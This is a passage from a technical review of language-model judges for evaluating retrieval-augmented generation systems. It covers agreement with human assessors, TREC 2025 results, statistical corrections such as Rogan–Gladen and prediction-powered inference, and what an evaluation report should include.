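| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.756 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.709 | 0.325 |
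| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.703 | 0.466 |

Mixtral 8x22B ranked first of 54 judges by kappa on the RAG answers but last of 21 on JudgeBench. Across the eight judges tested on both, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of results is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few judges. The correlations for MT-Bench and RewardBench are also weak, at about 0.1 each.

The reference answer probably explains much of this. On JudgeBench a judge has to work out which answer is right, while on the RAG answers it only has to compare two texts, which an older model can do well. A benchmark of hard reasoning problems is therefore a poor way to choose a judge that will have a reference. Mixtral also graded some of its own answers, but a bias toward them would more likely have lowered its agreement with people than raised it.

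Han and colleagues' published results pool all six datasets, so it is harder to tell whether a judge that does well on one kind of RAG question also does well on another. Human agreement suggests that the datasets may differ. Its kappa was only 0.562 on the 200 answers to the support questions that Yang and colleagues borrowed, compared with 0.801 for the full set, although the two papers may not have calculated it in the same way. The best judge reached 0.620.

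### Human and automatic assessment at TREC 2025

TREC is a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, its RAG track asked participants to answer 105 long, multi-part questions in up to 400 words each, with citations. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from NIST's human assessors with scores from language models.

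The main score is the share of vital facts that an answer fully covers. For 22 questions, assessors edited a list of facts that models had drafted, then checked the answers of 20 systems against it. Upadhyay and colleagues repeated the scoring with models doing more and more of the work. The published scores are rounded to two decimals, and these values of Kendall's tau come from those scores:

| Work done by models | Average score | Kendall's tau with human scores |
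|---|---|---|
| Drafting the list only | 0.25 | |
| Checking answers against the edited list | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Writing the final list and checking answers | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| All of this, plus choosing relevant documents | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The differences between the three tau values are too small to matter with 20 systems. The fully automatic procedure put 167 of the 190 pairs of systems in the same order as human scoring and reversed 15, and the rest were ties. Some of the pairs were easy to order because their scores were far apart, with human scores ranging from 0.06 to 0.39. Among the eight systems that the assessors scored highest, tau falls to about 0.5.

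GPT-4.1's absolute scores transferred less well than its ranking of the systems. It scored all 20 systems higher than the assessors did, by 0.09 on average, when both used the same edited list and the same answers.

Agreement was also weaker on single questions than on averages. Upadhyay and colleagues plotted each system's score on each question and found much more scatter than among the overall scores. On another measure, how many parts of the question an answer covers, scores on single questions scattered less when the model only checked answers against the edited list than when it also wrote the list, but the overall rankings agreed less well.

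On 17 of the questions, gpt-oss-120b and the assessors each judged whether the cited passage supported each sentence. Their rankings of the systems were again broadly similar, but the model was more lenient, and more so with some systems than others. It gave one system 0.68 where the assessors gave 0.41, and another 0.35 where they gave 0.31. The first system ranked 28th on the assessors' scores and 16th on the model's. The order of two systems in the middle of the table could therefore reverse depending on which scores were used.

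The search results show most clearly that models can pick out the same top systems as people while disagreeing with them about single passages. Assessors and models graded each passage's relevance from 0 to 4. The best model gave the same grade as the assessors on 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. (This counts a 3 instead of a 4 as a disagreement, so it makes the models look somewhat worse than they were.) But when Upadhyay and colleagues used an ensemble of models to score 46 search runs, the top ten contained the same runs as under human grading. A team could have relied on the models' grades to choose a search method, but if it had used them to decide which passages to show users, it would have disagreed with the assessors about most passages.

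## Why scores move, and how far they can be corrected

At TREC, GPT-4.1 scored all 20 systems higher than the human assessors did, yet put most of them in the same order. A simple model of a judge's mistakes explains how both can happen. Suppose a judge accepts a correct answer with probability s, its sensitivity, and rejects a wrong one with probability c, its specificity. If a share p of a system's answers is correct, the judge will on average report

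reported score = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

The first term covers correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that it lets through.

### Levels and gaps

Suppose a system gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, so p = 0.80. A judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.90 accepts 760 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, for a score of 0.78. A more lenient judge with s = 0.98 and c = 0.60 accepts 784 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, for a score of 0.864. Both judges are right on more than 90% of the answers, but their scores differ by 8.4 points.

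The direction of the error depends on the system as well as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true accuracy of

(1 − c) / ((1 − s) + (1 − c))

A judge overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. For the first judge the point is 0.67, so it reports 0.78 for a system with a true accuracy of 0.80, but 0.525 for a system with a true accuracy of 0.50. Knowing that a judge scored one system two points too low therefore doesn't tell you how to adjust its score for a much weaker one.

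The model also fits the 24-point gap between the judge and the entailment model in the VersionRAG comparison. The hand-checked sample implies a true accuracy of roughly 0.57, with s = 0.96 and c = 0.97 for the judge, and s = 0.55 and c = 0.98 for the entailment model. Nearly the whole gap therefore comes from the difference in s.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens to differences between systems:

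reported score = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × p

This is a straight line in p with slope s + c − 1, called Youden's J. If a judge has the same s and c for two systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by J. J is 0.85 for the first judge and 0.58 for the second, so a true gap of 0.10 is measured as 0.085 or 0.058. Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. If two systems with true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 answer separate sets of questions, detecting the gap takes about 1.4 times as many questions with the first judge as with perfect verdicts, and 2.2 times as many with the second. When J is 0, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its score contains no information about accuracy.

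J is also a better basis for choosing a judge than accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) gives an example with 20% positive cases. Judge A correctly labels 25% of the positives and 97.5% of the negatives, while judge B correctly labels 20% and 100%. B is slightly more accurate (84% against 83%), but A has the higher J (0.225 against 0.20) and would separate systems better. In simulations, choosing judges by accuracy or F1 produced roughly 30 to 50% more ranking error than choosing by balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) / 2.

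### When rankings survive

If s and c are the same for every system and J is positive, a more accurate system always has a higher expected score. Two judges that meet these conditions can therefore give every system different scores and still rank the systems in the same order, apart from chance.

If the judge's error rates differ between systems, the order can reverse. Suppose two systems have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.78, and the judge has s = 0.95 for both. If c is 0.90 for the first system and 0.60 for the second, their scores are 0.78 and 0.829, so the worse system leads by about 5 points. A much smaller difference in c is enough, since the better system loses its lead once c for the second system falls to about 0.82. Adding questions makes the wrong order look more certain without correcting it.

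A reversal of this kind appears in a test of real RAG systems by von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia passages. Three models wrote the answers:

| Model | True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score from the formula | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
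| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.329 | 94% | 32% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.315 | 93% | 38% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.304 | 88% | 43% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The judge put the three models in exactly the wrong order, because it accepted more wrong answers from the weaker ones. (The paper's own table of judge results lists a true accuracy of 0.21 for all three, which looks like a slip, since 0.21 is how often the search step succeeded. The accuracies above come from its main results for the same search method, and with them the formula reproduces the judge's scores.)

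Refusals may explain part of the difference. Qwen replied "I don't know" to 37.5% of the questions and Apertus to 3.2%. A refusal counts as a failure that a judge can easily recognise, so Qwen's failures were probably easier to spot on average.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found other causes in tests without an answer key. Judges overrated models from their own family and underrated models more accurate than themselves, since a judge can't reward a correct answer to a question it gets wrong.

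Grades can also have uneven errors, even when they agree well with people's grades overall. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) had six models grade 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their grades. On a sample, these averages agreed with trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. The averages differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' grades for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 of a grade and underrated those on another by 0.06.

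In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level many researchers would consider excellent. This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic difference looks statistically significant.

### Inverting the formula

If s and c are known, anyone can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

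p = (reported score + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the two judges above, it gives (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.80 and (0.864 − 0.40) / 0.58 = 0.80.

In practice, an evaluator has to estimate s and c from answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Let r be the reported score on n answers, and let the labelled sample contain m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers. The approximate variance that Lee and colleagues use is

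[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. The published interval also adjusts for small samples. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term, while a low J makes all three larger.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 0.1, but the judge's score is 0.30, which corresponds to a true accuracy of 0 when s = 0.90 and c = 0.70. For the same judge and a true accuracy of 0.80, the variance formula gives about 560 labels for an interval of about that width, split evenly between correct and wrong answers.

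The correction can return impossible values. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar, with GPT-5.4 as the classifier. On a labelled sample, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false alarm rate, estimated from only three mistakes, was therefore 3.2%. If it had flagged 2% of a group of pairs as similar, the corrected share of similar pairs would have been about −1.4%.

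### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require s and c. People label a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the human and judge scores to the judge's average on the rest:

estimate = judge's mean on unlabelled answers + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

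Suppose the judge's scores average 0.86 on several thousand answers. On the labelled sample, human scores average 0.80 and the judge's average 0.88, so the judge scores 0.08 too high on average. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.86 gives a corrected estimate of 0.78. The same calculation works for grades, provided that people and the judge use the same scale.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

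estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on unlabelled answers − judge's mean on the labelled sample)

The estimator is ordinary PPI at λ = 1 and uses only the human labels at λ = 0. The value of λ is close to 1 when the judge is good and there are many more unlabelled answers than labelled ones, and close to 0 when the judge is useless.

The methods differ a good deal in precision. The table shows the expected estimates and 95% intervals that the published formulas give for the two judges above. The true accuracy is set to 0.80, with 1,000 answers that only the judge scores and a random sample of 200 that people also label.

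| Method | Judge with s = 0.95, c = 0.90 | Judge with s = 0.98, c = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 0.78 ± 0.026 | 0.864 ± 0.021 |
| Human labels alone | 0.80 ± 0.055 | 0.80 ± 0.055 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.80 ± 0.049 | 0.80 ± 0.071 |
| PPI | 0.80 ± 0.042 | 0.80 ± 0.047 |
| PPI++ | 0.80 ± 0.037 | 0.80 ± 0.044 |

The lenient judge's uncorrected score has the narrowest interval in the table, but it excludes the true value. For the same judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than using the 200 labels alone.

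*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen. It also compares the methods on 414 to 494 human choices between pairs of chatbots, using a tenth of the choices as labels. The average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which at the upper end covers almost every possible answer.

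Arawjo expresses the benefit of a judge as a number of human labels. With m labels out of N answers and a correlation of ρ between judge and human scores,

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

In the essay example, the correction made 30 labels per topic about as informative as 47 would be without it, and the false difference between topics was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the procedure with 300 random samples of essays to label, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance.

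### Which assumption to rely on

PPI needs labels for a random sample of the answers being scored. Suppose a team instead tests the first judge on a labelled set in which half the answers are wrong. The judge gives that set 0.525 instead of 0.50, so PPI subtracts 0.025 from every score. For the system whose true score is 0.80, this changes the judge's 0.78 to 0.755, which is further from the truth. Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.80, because s and c don't depend on how many answers are correct. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

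That advantage depends on s and c being the same for the labelled answers and the ones being scored. If a team in the earlier example of a reversed ranking measured the judge's error rates on the first system and used them for both, the second system's corrected accuracy would be (0.829 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 0.858. The worse system's lead would grow from 0.049 to 0.058, because dividing by J enlarges the error along with the real difference.

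Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real answers. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +0.048 | |
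| Judge alone, uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Only PPI++ ranked the two models correctly, but it overstated the difference between them so much that its interval excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, where J was higher and more similar for the two models, PPI++ estimated the difference at −0.009, when the true difference was +0.003. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates estimated it at −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero.

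When comparing two RAG systems, it is therefore safer to use PPI++ with a random sample of labelled answers from each. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) also concludes that human labels from both systems can estimate or limit an error that differs between them. This requires a lot of labelling when there are many systems, because each new one needs its own labels.

The sample also has to be chosen in advance or at random. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. A team that keeps labelling only the answers that look suspicious would need one of the newer versions that let earlier results guide the choice.

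### ARES: PPI for RAG systems

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applied prediction-powered inference (PPI) to RAG evaluation. It used a language model to write questions and answers from a document collection, including deliberately wrong answers and mismatched passages. It then trained three small judges on this data, one each for the relevance of the passages, the faithfulness of the answer and the answer's relevance to the question. The judges scored the RAG systems, and *ARES* used PPI with at least 150 human-labelled examples to correct each system's average scores.

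The main test used nine mock systems with known success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points. These are averages over six datasets, calculated from the published results:

| Method | Kendall's tau, passage relevance | Kendall's tau, answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS 0.0.18 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ARES judges without PPI | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ARES with PPI | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They used RAGAS 0.0.18 with GPT-3.5, and RAGAS has changed a great deal since that version. Neither metric measures factual correctness.

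Most of ARES's lead on answer relevance came from its trained judges. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and reversing one pair changes tau by 0.056, so PPI corrected less than one pair per dataset on average. Even that is a little surprising, because ARES used one set of 300 labels for all nine systems. Ordinary PPI would then add the same amount to every score, which would not change their order. The small gain must come from some other detail of the procedure.

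On real RAG systems, the intervals were on average 7.4 points wide for passage relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance, and they contained the true value more than 95% of the time. Intervals that wide often can't separate two systems a few points apart, even if the estimates are in the right order.

A separate test of faithfulness shows that human labels can correct a judge's average without correcting its individual verdicts. On answers from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations, the ARES judge was right only 62.5% of the time. With 200 human labels, ARES still estimated the share of faithful answers at 0.478, close to the true 0.458. Using the same judge to remove unfaithful answers would have misclassified more than a third of the answers.

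### A Bayesian model of the whole system

A single s and c treat all wrong answers alike. Von Däniken and colleagues' model instead separates three yes-or-no questions: whether the search step found everything needed (R), whether the system abstained by saying that it didn't know (A), and whether its answer was correct (T). Their joint probability follows the order in which the system works:

P(R, A, T) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(T | A, R)

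A fourth quantity, generator success, is derived from these. The answering model succeeds if it answers correctly after a successful search or abstains after a failed one. On Natural Questions with one search method, Apertus, Gemma and Qwen gave correct answers at nearly the same rate (0.239, 0.242 and 0.243), but their generator success was 0.164, 0.414 and 0.496, because Apertus rarely abstained when the search failed. The measure penalises a correct answer from memory after a failed search, even though some users would be happy to receive one.

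The model is Bayesian: it starts with a range of possible values for each probability and narrows that range as data arrive. It can therefore combine answers that people have fully labelled with answers that only a judge has scored. The judge's error rates can differ for each combination of R, A and T, so the fitted model can show that a judge makes fewer errors on refusals than on wrong answers.

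The extra judge scores helped very little. For Apertus on HotpotQA, adding 5,000 answers scored only by GPT-4o mini to 200 human-labelled answers narrowed the 95% interval for the share of correct answers from 0.125 to 0.115. The average error of the estimate barely changed. Interval width falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the 5,000 judge scores narrowed the interval about as much as 35 more human labels would have. Because J was only 0.45 for Apertus, even unlimited judge scores would not have helped much more.

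### What a correction can't fix

A judge's error rates depend on the kinds of questions in the test. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of wrong dates but only 60% of wrong answers to questions that need a long list. If the wrong answers on a test are half dates and half lists, the judge rejects 77.5% of them, so c is 0.775. If the wrong answers on the next test are mostly lists, c will be lower, and a correction based on the old value will overstate accuracy. An evaluator can correct each kind of question separately, but then needs enough labels for each kind.

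Correcting for one known bias can also make scores less accurate. Judges often prefer long answers, so an evaluator might adjust the scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this adjustment on a set of news summaries where people also rated longer ones higher. The adjustment lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 0.52 to 0.43.

Human labels contain errors too, and PPI carries them into its estimate. If people accept every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, a system with a true score of 0.80 will average 0.82 in human labels. The PPI estimate will then approach 0.82 however many answers people label. In von Däniken and colleagues' HotpotQA test, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, including articles and capital letters. Some of the "wrong" answers that GPT-4o mini accepted were therefore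 probably right but worded differently, so the judge's real error rate may be lower than the one in the table.

A judge that grades from 1 to 5 has 20 independent error rates rather than two, four for each true grade, so 200 labels would provide only about ten per rate. PPI can estimate an average grade without these rates. Chen and colleagues show that its intervals can be narrower still if the evaluator first estimates the average human grade that corresponds to each judge grade, because a one-point difference in the judge's grades may not equal a one-point difference in human grades.

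Claim-based scores have another source of error, because the model can split an answer into claims badly before it checks any of them. The s and c of the entailment check don't account for those mistakes. An evaluator could still use PPI by having people split and check the claims in a sample of answers, then comparing their score for each answer with the framework's. This takes far longer than marking each answer right or wrong.

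None of these methods can reconcile metrics with different definitions. RAGAS gave the answer about Einstein's birthday and violin a faithfulness of 0.50, and DeepEval's default gave it 1.00, even with a judge that made no errors. In both cases s and c are 1, so there is no judge error to correct. If people labelled a sample under the RAGAS definition, PPI could turn DeepEval's average into an estimate of the RAGAS average, but only because the people had applied that definition when labelling.

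## How to report a comparison

Most published evaluations leave out information needed to correct a judge's errors. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the source omitted at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the temperature. When several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. These were general tests of language models, and a RAG score from a judge model needs even more explanation.

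### What to include

| Item | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Definition, library version and every setting | Readers take an F1 of 0.67 to mean that 67% of the answers were right |
| Judge | Exact model version, provider, reasoning setting and dates of use | Readers treat scores from two judges as one series |
| Instructions | Full prompt and rubric, and which texts the judge saw | A rating of plausibility passes for faithfulness |
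| Scale | Original grades and the conversion formula | A grade of 3 becomes 0.50 in one report and 0.60 in another |
| Refusals | Number for each system and their effect on the score | A cautious system looks inaccurate, or a silent one looks faithful |
| Missing scores | Number for each system and the rule for them | The average covers only the answers that were easy to score |
| Runs | Number of runs and share of verdicts that changed | A lead disappears when someone repeats the scoring |
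| Uncertainty | Interval on the difference between systems, paired by question | Chance passes for an improvement |
| Human check | For each system, shares of correct answers passed and wrong answers caught | A system leads because the judge misses more of its errors |
| Records | Stored answers, retrieved passages and raw judge replies | Nobody can score the same answers with another judge |

A report needs more than the judge's name, because the service that runs a model can also affect its output. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) replaced a planned Google judge that kept failing format checks, then traced the failures to the batch service, which hadn't enforced the required format. It also had to raise a Claude judge's output limit from 64 to 512 tokens, because the judge's reasoning was using up the space for its score. Hosted models can also change over time, so *Can LLM-as-a-Judge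 Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists an access date and an identifier for each closed judge.

The judge's instructions should be final before it scores the answers used in the comparison. Otherwise a team can keep rewording its rubric until its own system leads. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a government network called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends adjusting prompts on different items from those used for the final results.

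Reports need to state how they score unreadable judge replies, because published rules differ. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* gives each unreadable reply a random positive or negative label and keeps it in the total. In a pass-or-fail RAG score, that rule would add about 5 points for every 10% of replies that were unreadable, regardless of answer quality.

Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they had pairs of judges debate each verdict. Their program counted any unreadable reply in the opening round as a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points during the debate, but the program didn't record how often it applied the rule, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate itself.

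*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach, used in software that helps consultants decide whether a client's RAG system is ready for release. When a judge's reply is malformed, the software sends the case to a person instead of turning the reply into a score.

An uncertainty interval on the difference between two systems' scores is more useful than a separate interval for each system. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for the lower score runs from 74% to 89%, and the guide suggests that overlapping intervals may leave no reason to think either model is better.

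That is true of 100 questions. Even if the models differed on only four questions and the same model did better on all four, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. But the rule can fail on larger tests. With the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the separate intervals still overlap slightly (80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%), but the interval for the difference, 0.9 to 7.1 points, excludes zero.

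Pairing the answers by question usually narrows the interval further. If the better model alone is right on 60 of the 1,000 questions and the other alone is right on 20, the interval becomes 2.3 to 5.7 points. Fiedler adds that a report should state which kinds of uncertainty its interval covers, since the choice of questions, the choice of labelled answers and repeated runs of the judge are separate sources.

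### Where the published protocols differ

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum test for a judge before anyone uses it. Yang and colleagues list what readers need in order to check a published result. Zeloni and colleagues retest the judge for every new area in which a client uses a RAG system.

| | Norman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Zeloni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | At least two public benchmarks, one for preference and one for correctness | Number of valid and readable examples in each dataset | At least 30 of the client's own cases for a quick check, 100 or more for decisions |
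| Human agreement | Cohen's kappa as the main figure | No set measure | Kappa and other measures, with 95% intervals |
| Repeated scoring | At least three runs at temperature 0, without stored replies | Correlation between errors if several judges vote | No set number |
| Order of answers | Swap them. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | Swap them, and pad answers to test for length bias | No test |
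| Unreadable replies | No rule | Success rate and fallback rule | Mark the metric as failed and send the case to a person |

Government guidance is broader. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft set of voluntary practices in early 2026, and the international network built on that draft. The network's guide recommends using the same rubric and judge for every system, comparing the judge's ratings with people's on a representative sample, and keeping the judge's full replies. It doesn't specify which steps a team with little money should take first.

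The protocols disagree most about whose data to test a judge on. For RAG, Zeloni and colleagues have the better case. They had GPT-4o score the faithfulness of 100 answers from each of 12 RAG datasets and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random supported answer above a random unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o's AUROC ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on a set of expert questions, which is too wide a range to be mostly chance. (The reference labels came from language models that the dataset's makers had calibrated against people, so they aren't a perfect standard.)

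The language of the answers matters too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews 33 papers and describes one in which a judge built for five languages was compared with human ratings only in English. A company whose customers write in French should check its judge against human labels on French answers.

Kappa is also a poor main figure on its own, because it depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge that passes 95% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.85 if half the answers are correct, but 0.74 if 90% are. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) instead reports the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates with intervals and checking whether they differ between the systems being compared.

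A report shouldn't correct two systems' scores with the same judge error rates if those rates clearly differ between the systems. Shared rates can also mislead when the data show no clear difference. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in the judge's J between the two models included zero (−0.25 to 0.02), but correcting with shared rates still gave one model a false lead.

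Testing a judge and using PPI also require different sets of labelled answers. In Zeloni and colleagues' protocol, the rarer label must make up at least 30% of the set, and some cases must be borderline. Such a set is a good test of a judge but unsuitable for PPI, which needs a random sample. However, if 90% of a system's answers are correct, a random sample of 100 will include only about ten wrong answers, too few to measure how well the judge catches them. A team can label a random sample for the PPI estimate and extra wrong answers for testing the judge, as long as it keeps the two groups separate.

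### Replacing the judge

Sooner or later a provider withdraws the judge model or a team wants a better one. Suppose a company has scored two versions of its RAG system with one judge and switches to a stricter judge for the third:

| System | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Version 2 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Version 3 | Not scored | 0.75 |

If the company had published only each version's original score, the series would read 0.78, 0.82, 0.75, and version 3 would look worse than version 2. The new judge's column shows an improvement of 0.04. To fill that column, the company needs to have kept the old answers, along with the questions, references and retrieved passages. Running the old system again could produce different answers, so it wouldn't be a reliable substitute.

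The report should include both columns and never place a new system's score beside an old one from another judge. The company should not fill the gap in the table by adding 0.11 or 0.12 to version 3's score, because a change of judge can affect systems unequally, as it did in Mohammadi's pilot. It should score version 3 with the old judge too, if that judge is still available. If the old answers are gone, the company has to start a new series.

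Human labels can be reused when the judge changes. Zeloni and colleagues discard a judge's test results whenever the model version changes, but as Fiedler points out, the new judge can score the answers that people have already labelled. Version 3 still needs its own labels for PPI. A team that tries many judges on the same 100 labels should also expect the best judge's agreement to be somewhat inflated, because luck partly determines which judge comes out on top.

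A provider can also update a hosted model without changing its name. To detect this, a team can rescore a fixed set of old answers at every release and compare any shift with the judge's normal variation between runs. If two runs usually disagree on 5% of verdicts, a rerun on 100 answers typically moves the average by about 2 points, so a shift of 6 points would suggest that the judge has changed.

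### How many answers to label

If two people each spend three minutes on every answer, 100 answers take 10 hours of work. The table gives rough 95% intervals for different numbers of labels. The accuracy column assumes a random sample, and the last column assumes a set in which 30% of the answers are wrong.

| Labelled answers | Hours of work | System accuracy near 0.80 | Share of wrong answers caught, near 0.90 |
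|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | ± 0.14 | ± 0.20 |
| 100 | 10 | ± 0.08 | ± 0.11 |
| 200 | 20 | ± 0.06 | ± 0.08 |
| 400 | 40 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.05 |

Thirty labels can be enough to detect a very bad judge, but they are too few to establish that a judge is good. Even 300 may be too few to tell whether a weak judge is better than guessing. In a pilot with 300 answers, Zeloni and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.56 for GPT-4.1 nano, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.63. On 1,200 answers, the AUROC was 0.60 and the interval excluded 0.5. The judge's weakness wasn't apparent from its replies, which were all well formed and had plausible explanations.

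With 100 labels for comparing two systems, it is usually best to label both systems' answers to the same 50 random questions. More expensive checks can also be limited to a subset. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses GPT-5.4 mini as its main judge. On one subset of the answers, it also uses three runs of that judge, five other judges and several human graders.

Labels can't make up for too few test cases. In simulations by Zeloni and colleagues where a new version was truly 5 points worse than the old one, their stricter release rule still approved it 30% of the time with 100 test cases and 22% with 200. With 200 cases, the rule also held back 24% of new versions that were no worse.

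A team with no human labels can insert known errors into correct answers and count how many the judge catches, though real errors may be harder to spot. It can also use questions with short, definite answers, on which judges rarely disagree. Agreement between judges is not a substitute for labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested five judges on three datasets and found that clarifying the rubric without using human labels made the judges agree more with one another, but no more with people. Without labels, the team should report that the judge accepted 84% of the answers, not that 84% were correct.

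### A worked report

Suppose a company compares two RAG systems on 500 questions, all of which its documents can answer. The shortest report would be:

> System A: 0.84. System B: 0.80.

If a report gives only the average scores of two systems, a reader can conclude only that some procedure gave one of them the higher average. The numbers could be F1 scores, converted grades or shares of correct answers. The same gap could be two answers on a test of 50 questions or 20 on a test of 500.

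A fuller report adds a second judge from another company, a claim-based score and human labels for both systems' answers to 100 random questions. The judges mark each answer correct or incorrect against the reference, and refusals count as incorrect. RAGAS F1 covers the 462 questions on which both systems received a score. (A real report would also give the exact judge versions, dates, prompts, RAGAS settings and results of repeated runs.)

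| Measure | Answers scored, A and B | A | B | A − B, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, judge X | 500, 500 | 0.84 | 0.80 | +0.040 (0.001 to 0.079) |
| Correct, judge Y | 500, 500 | 0.76 | 0.77 | −0.010 (−0.050 to 0.030) |
| RAGAS F1 | 488, 471 | 0.71 | 0.69 | +0.020 (−0.010 to 0.050) |
| Refused | 500, 500 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.070 (−0.094 to −0.046) |
| Wrong but not refused, judge Y | 500, 500 | 0.23 | 0.15 | +0.080 (0.036 to 0.124) |
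| Correct, human labels | 100, 100 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.010 (−0.095 to 0.075) |
| Correct, human labels and judge Y (PPI++) | 500, 500 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.010 (−0.077 to 0.057) |

The labelled answers also show how each judge treated each system:

| Judge | Correct answers passed, A | Correct answers passed, B | Wrong answers caught, A | Wrong answers caught, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75 of 78 | 75 of 79 | 12 of 22 | 16 of 21 |
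| Y | 74 of 78 | 75 of 79 | 20 of 22 | 19 of 21 |

A's lead in the short report came from judge X, which missed almost half of A's wrong answers in the sample. It missed fewer of B's, perhaps because many of B's failures were refusals, which are easy to recognise. The sample had so few wrong answers that the difference in misses could be due to chance, but neither judge Y's scores nor the human labels put A ahead.

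RAGAS doesn't show which system is better either. On 38 questions, it gave no score to at least one system. Depending on what the missing scores would have been, the average difference could be anywhere from −0.06 to +0.09.

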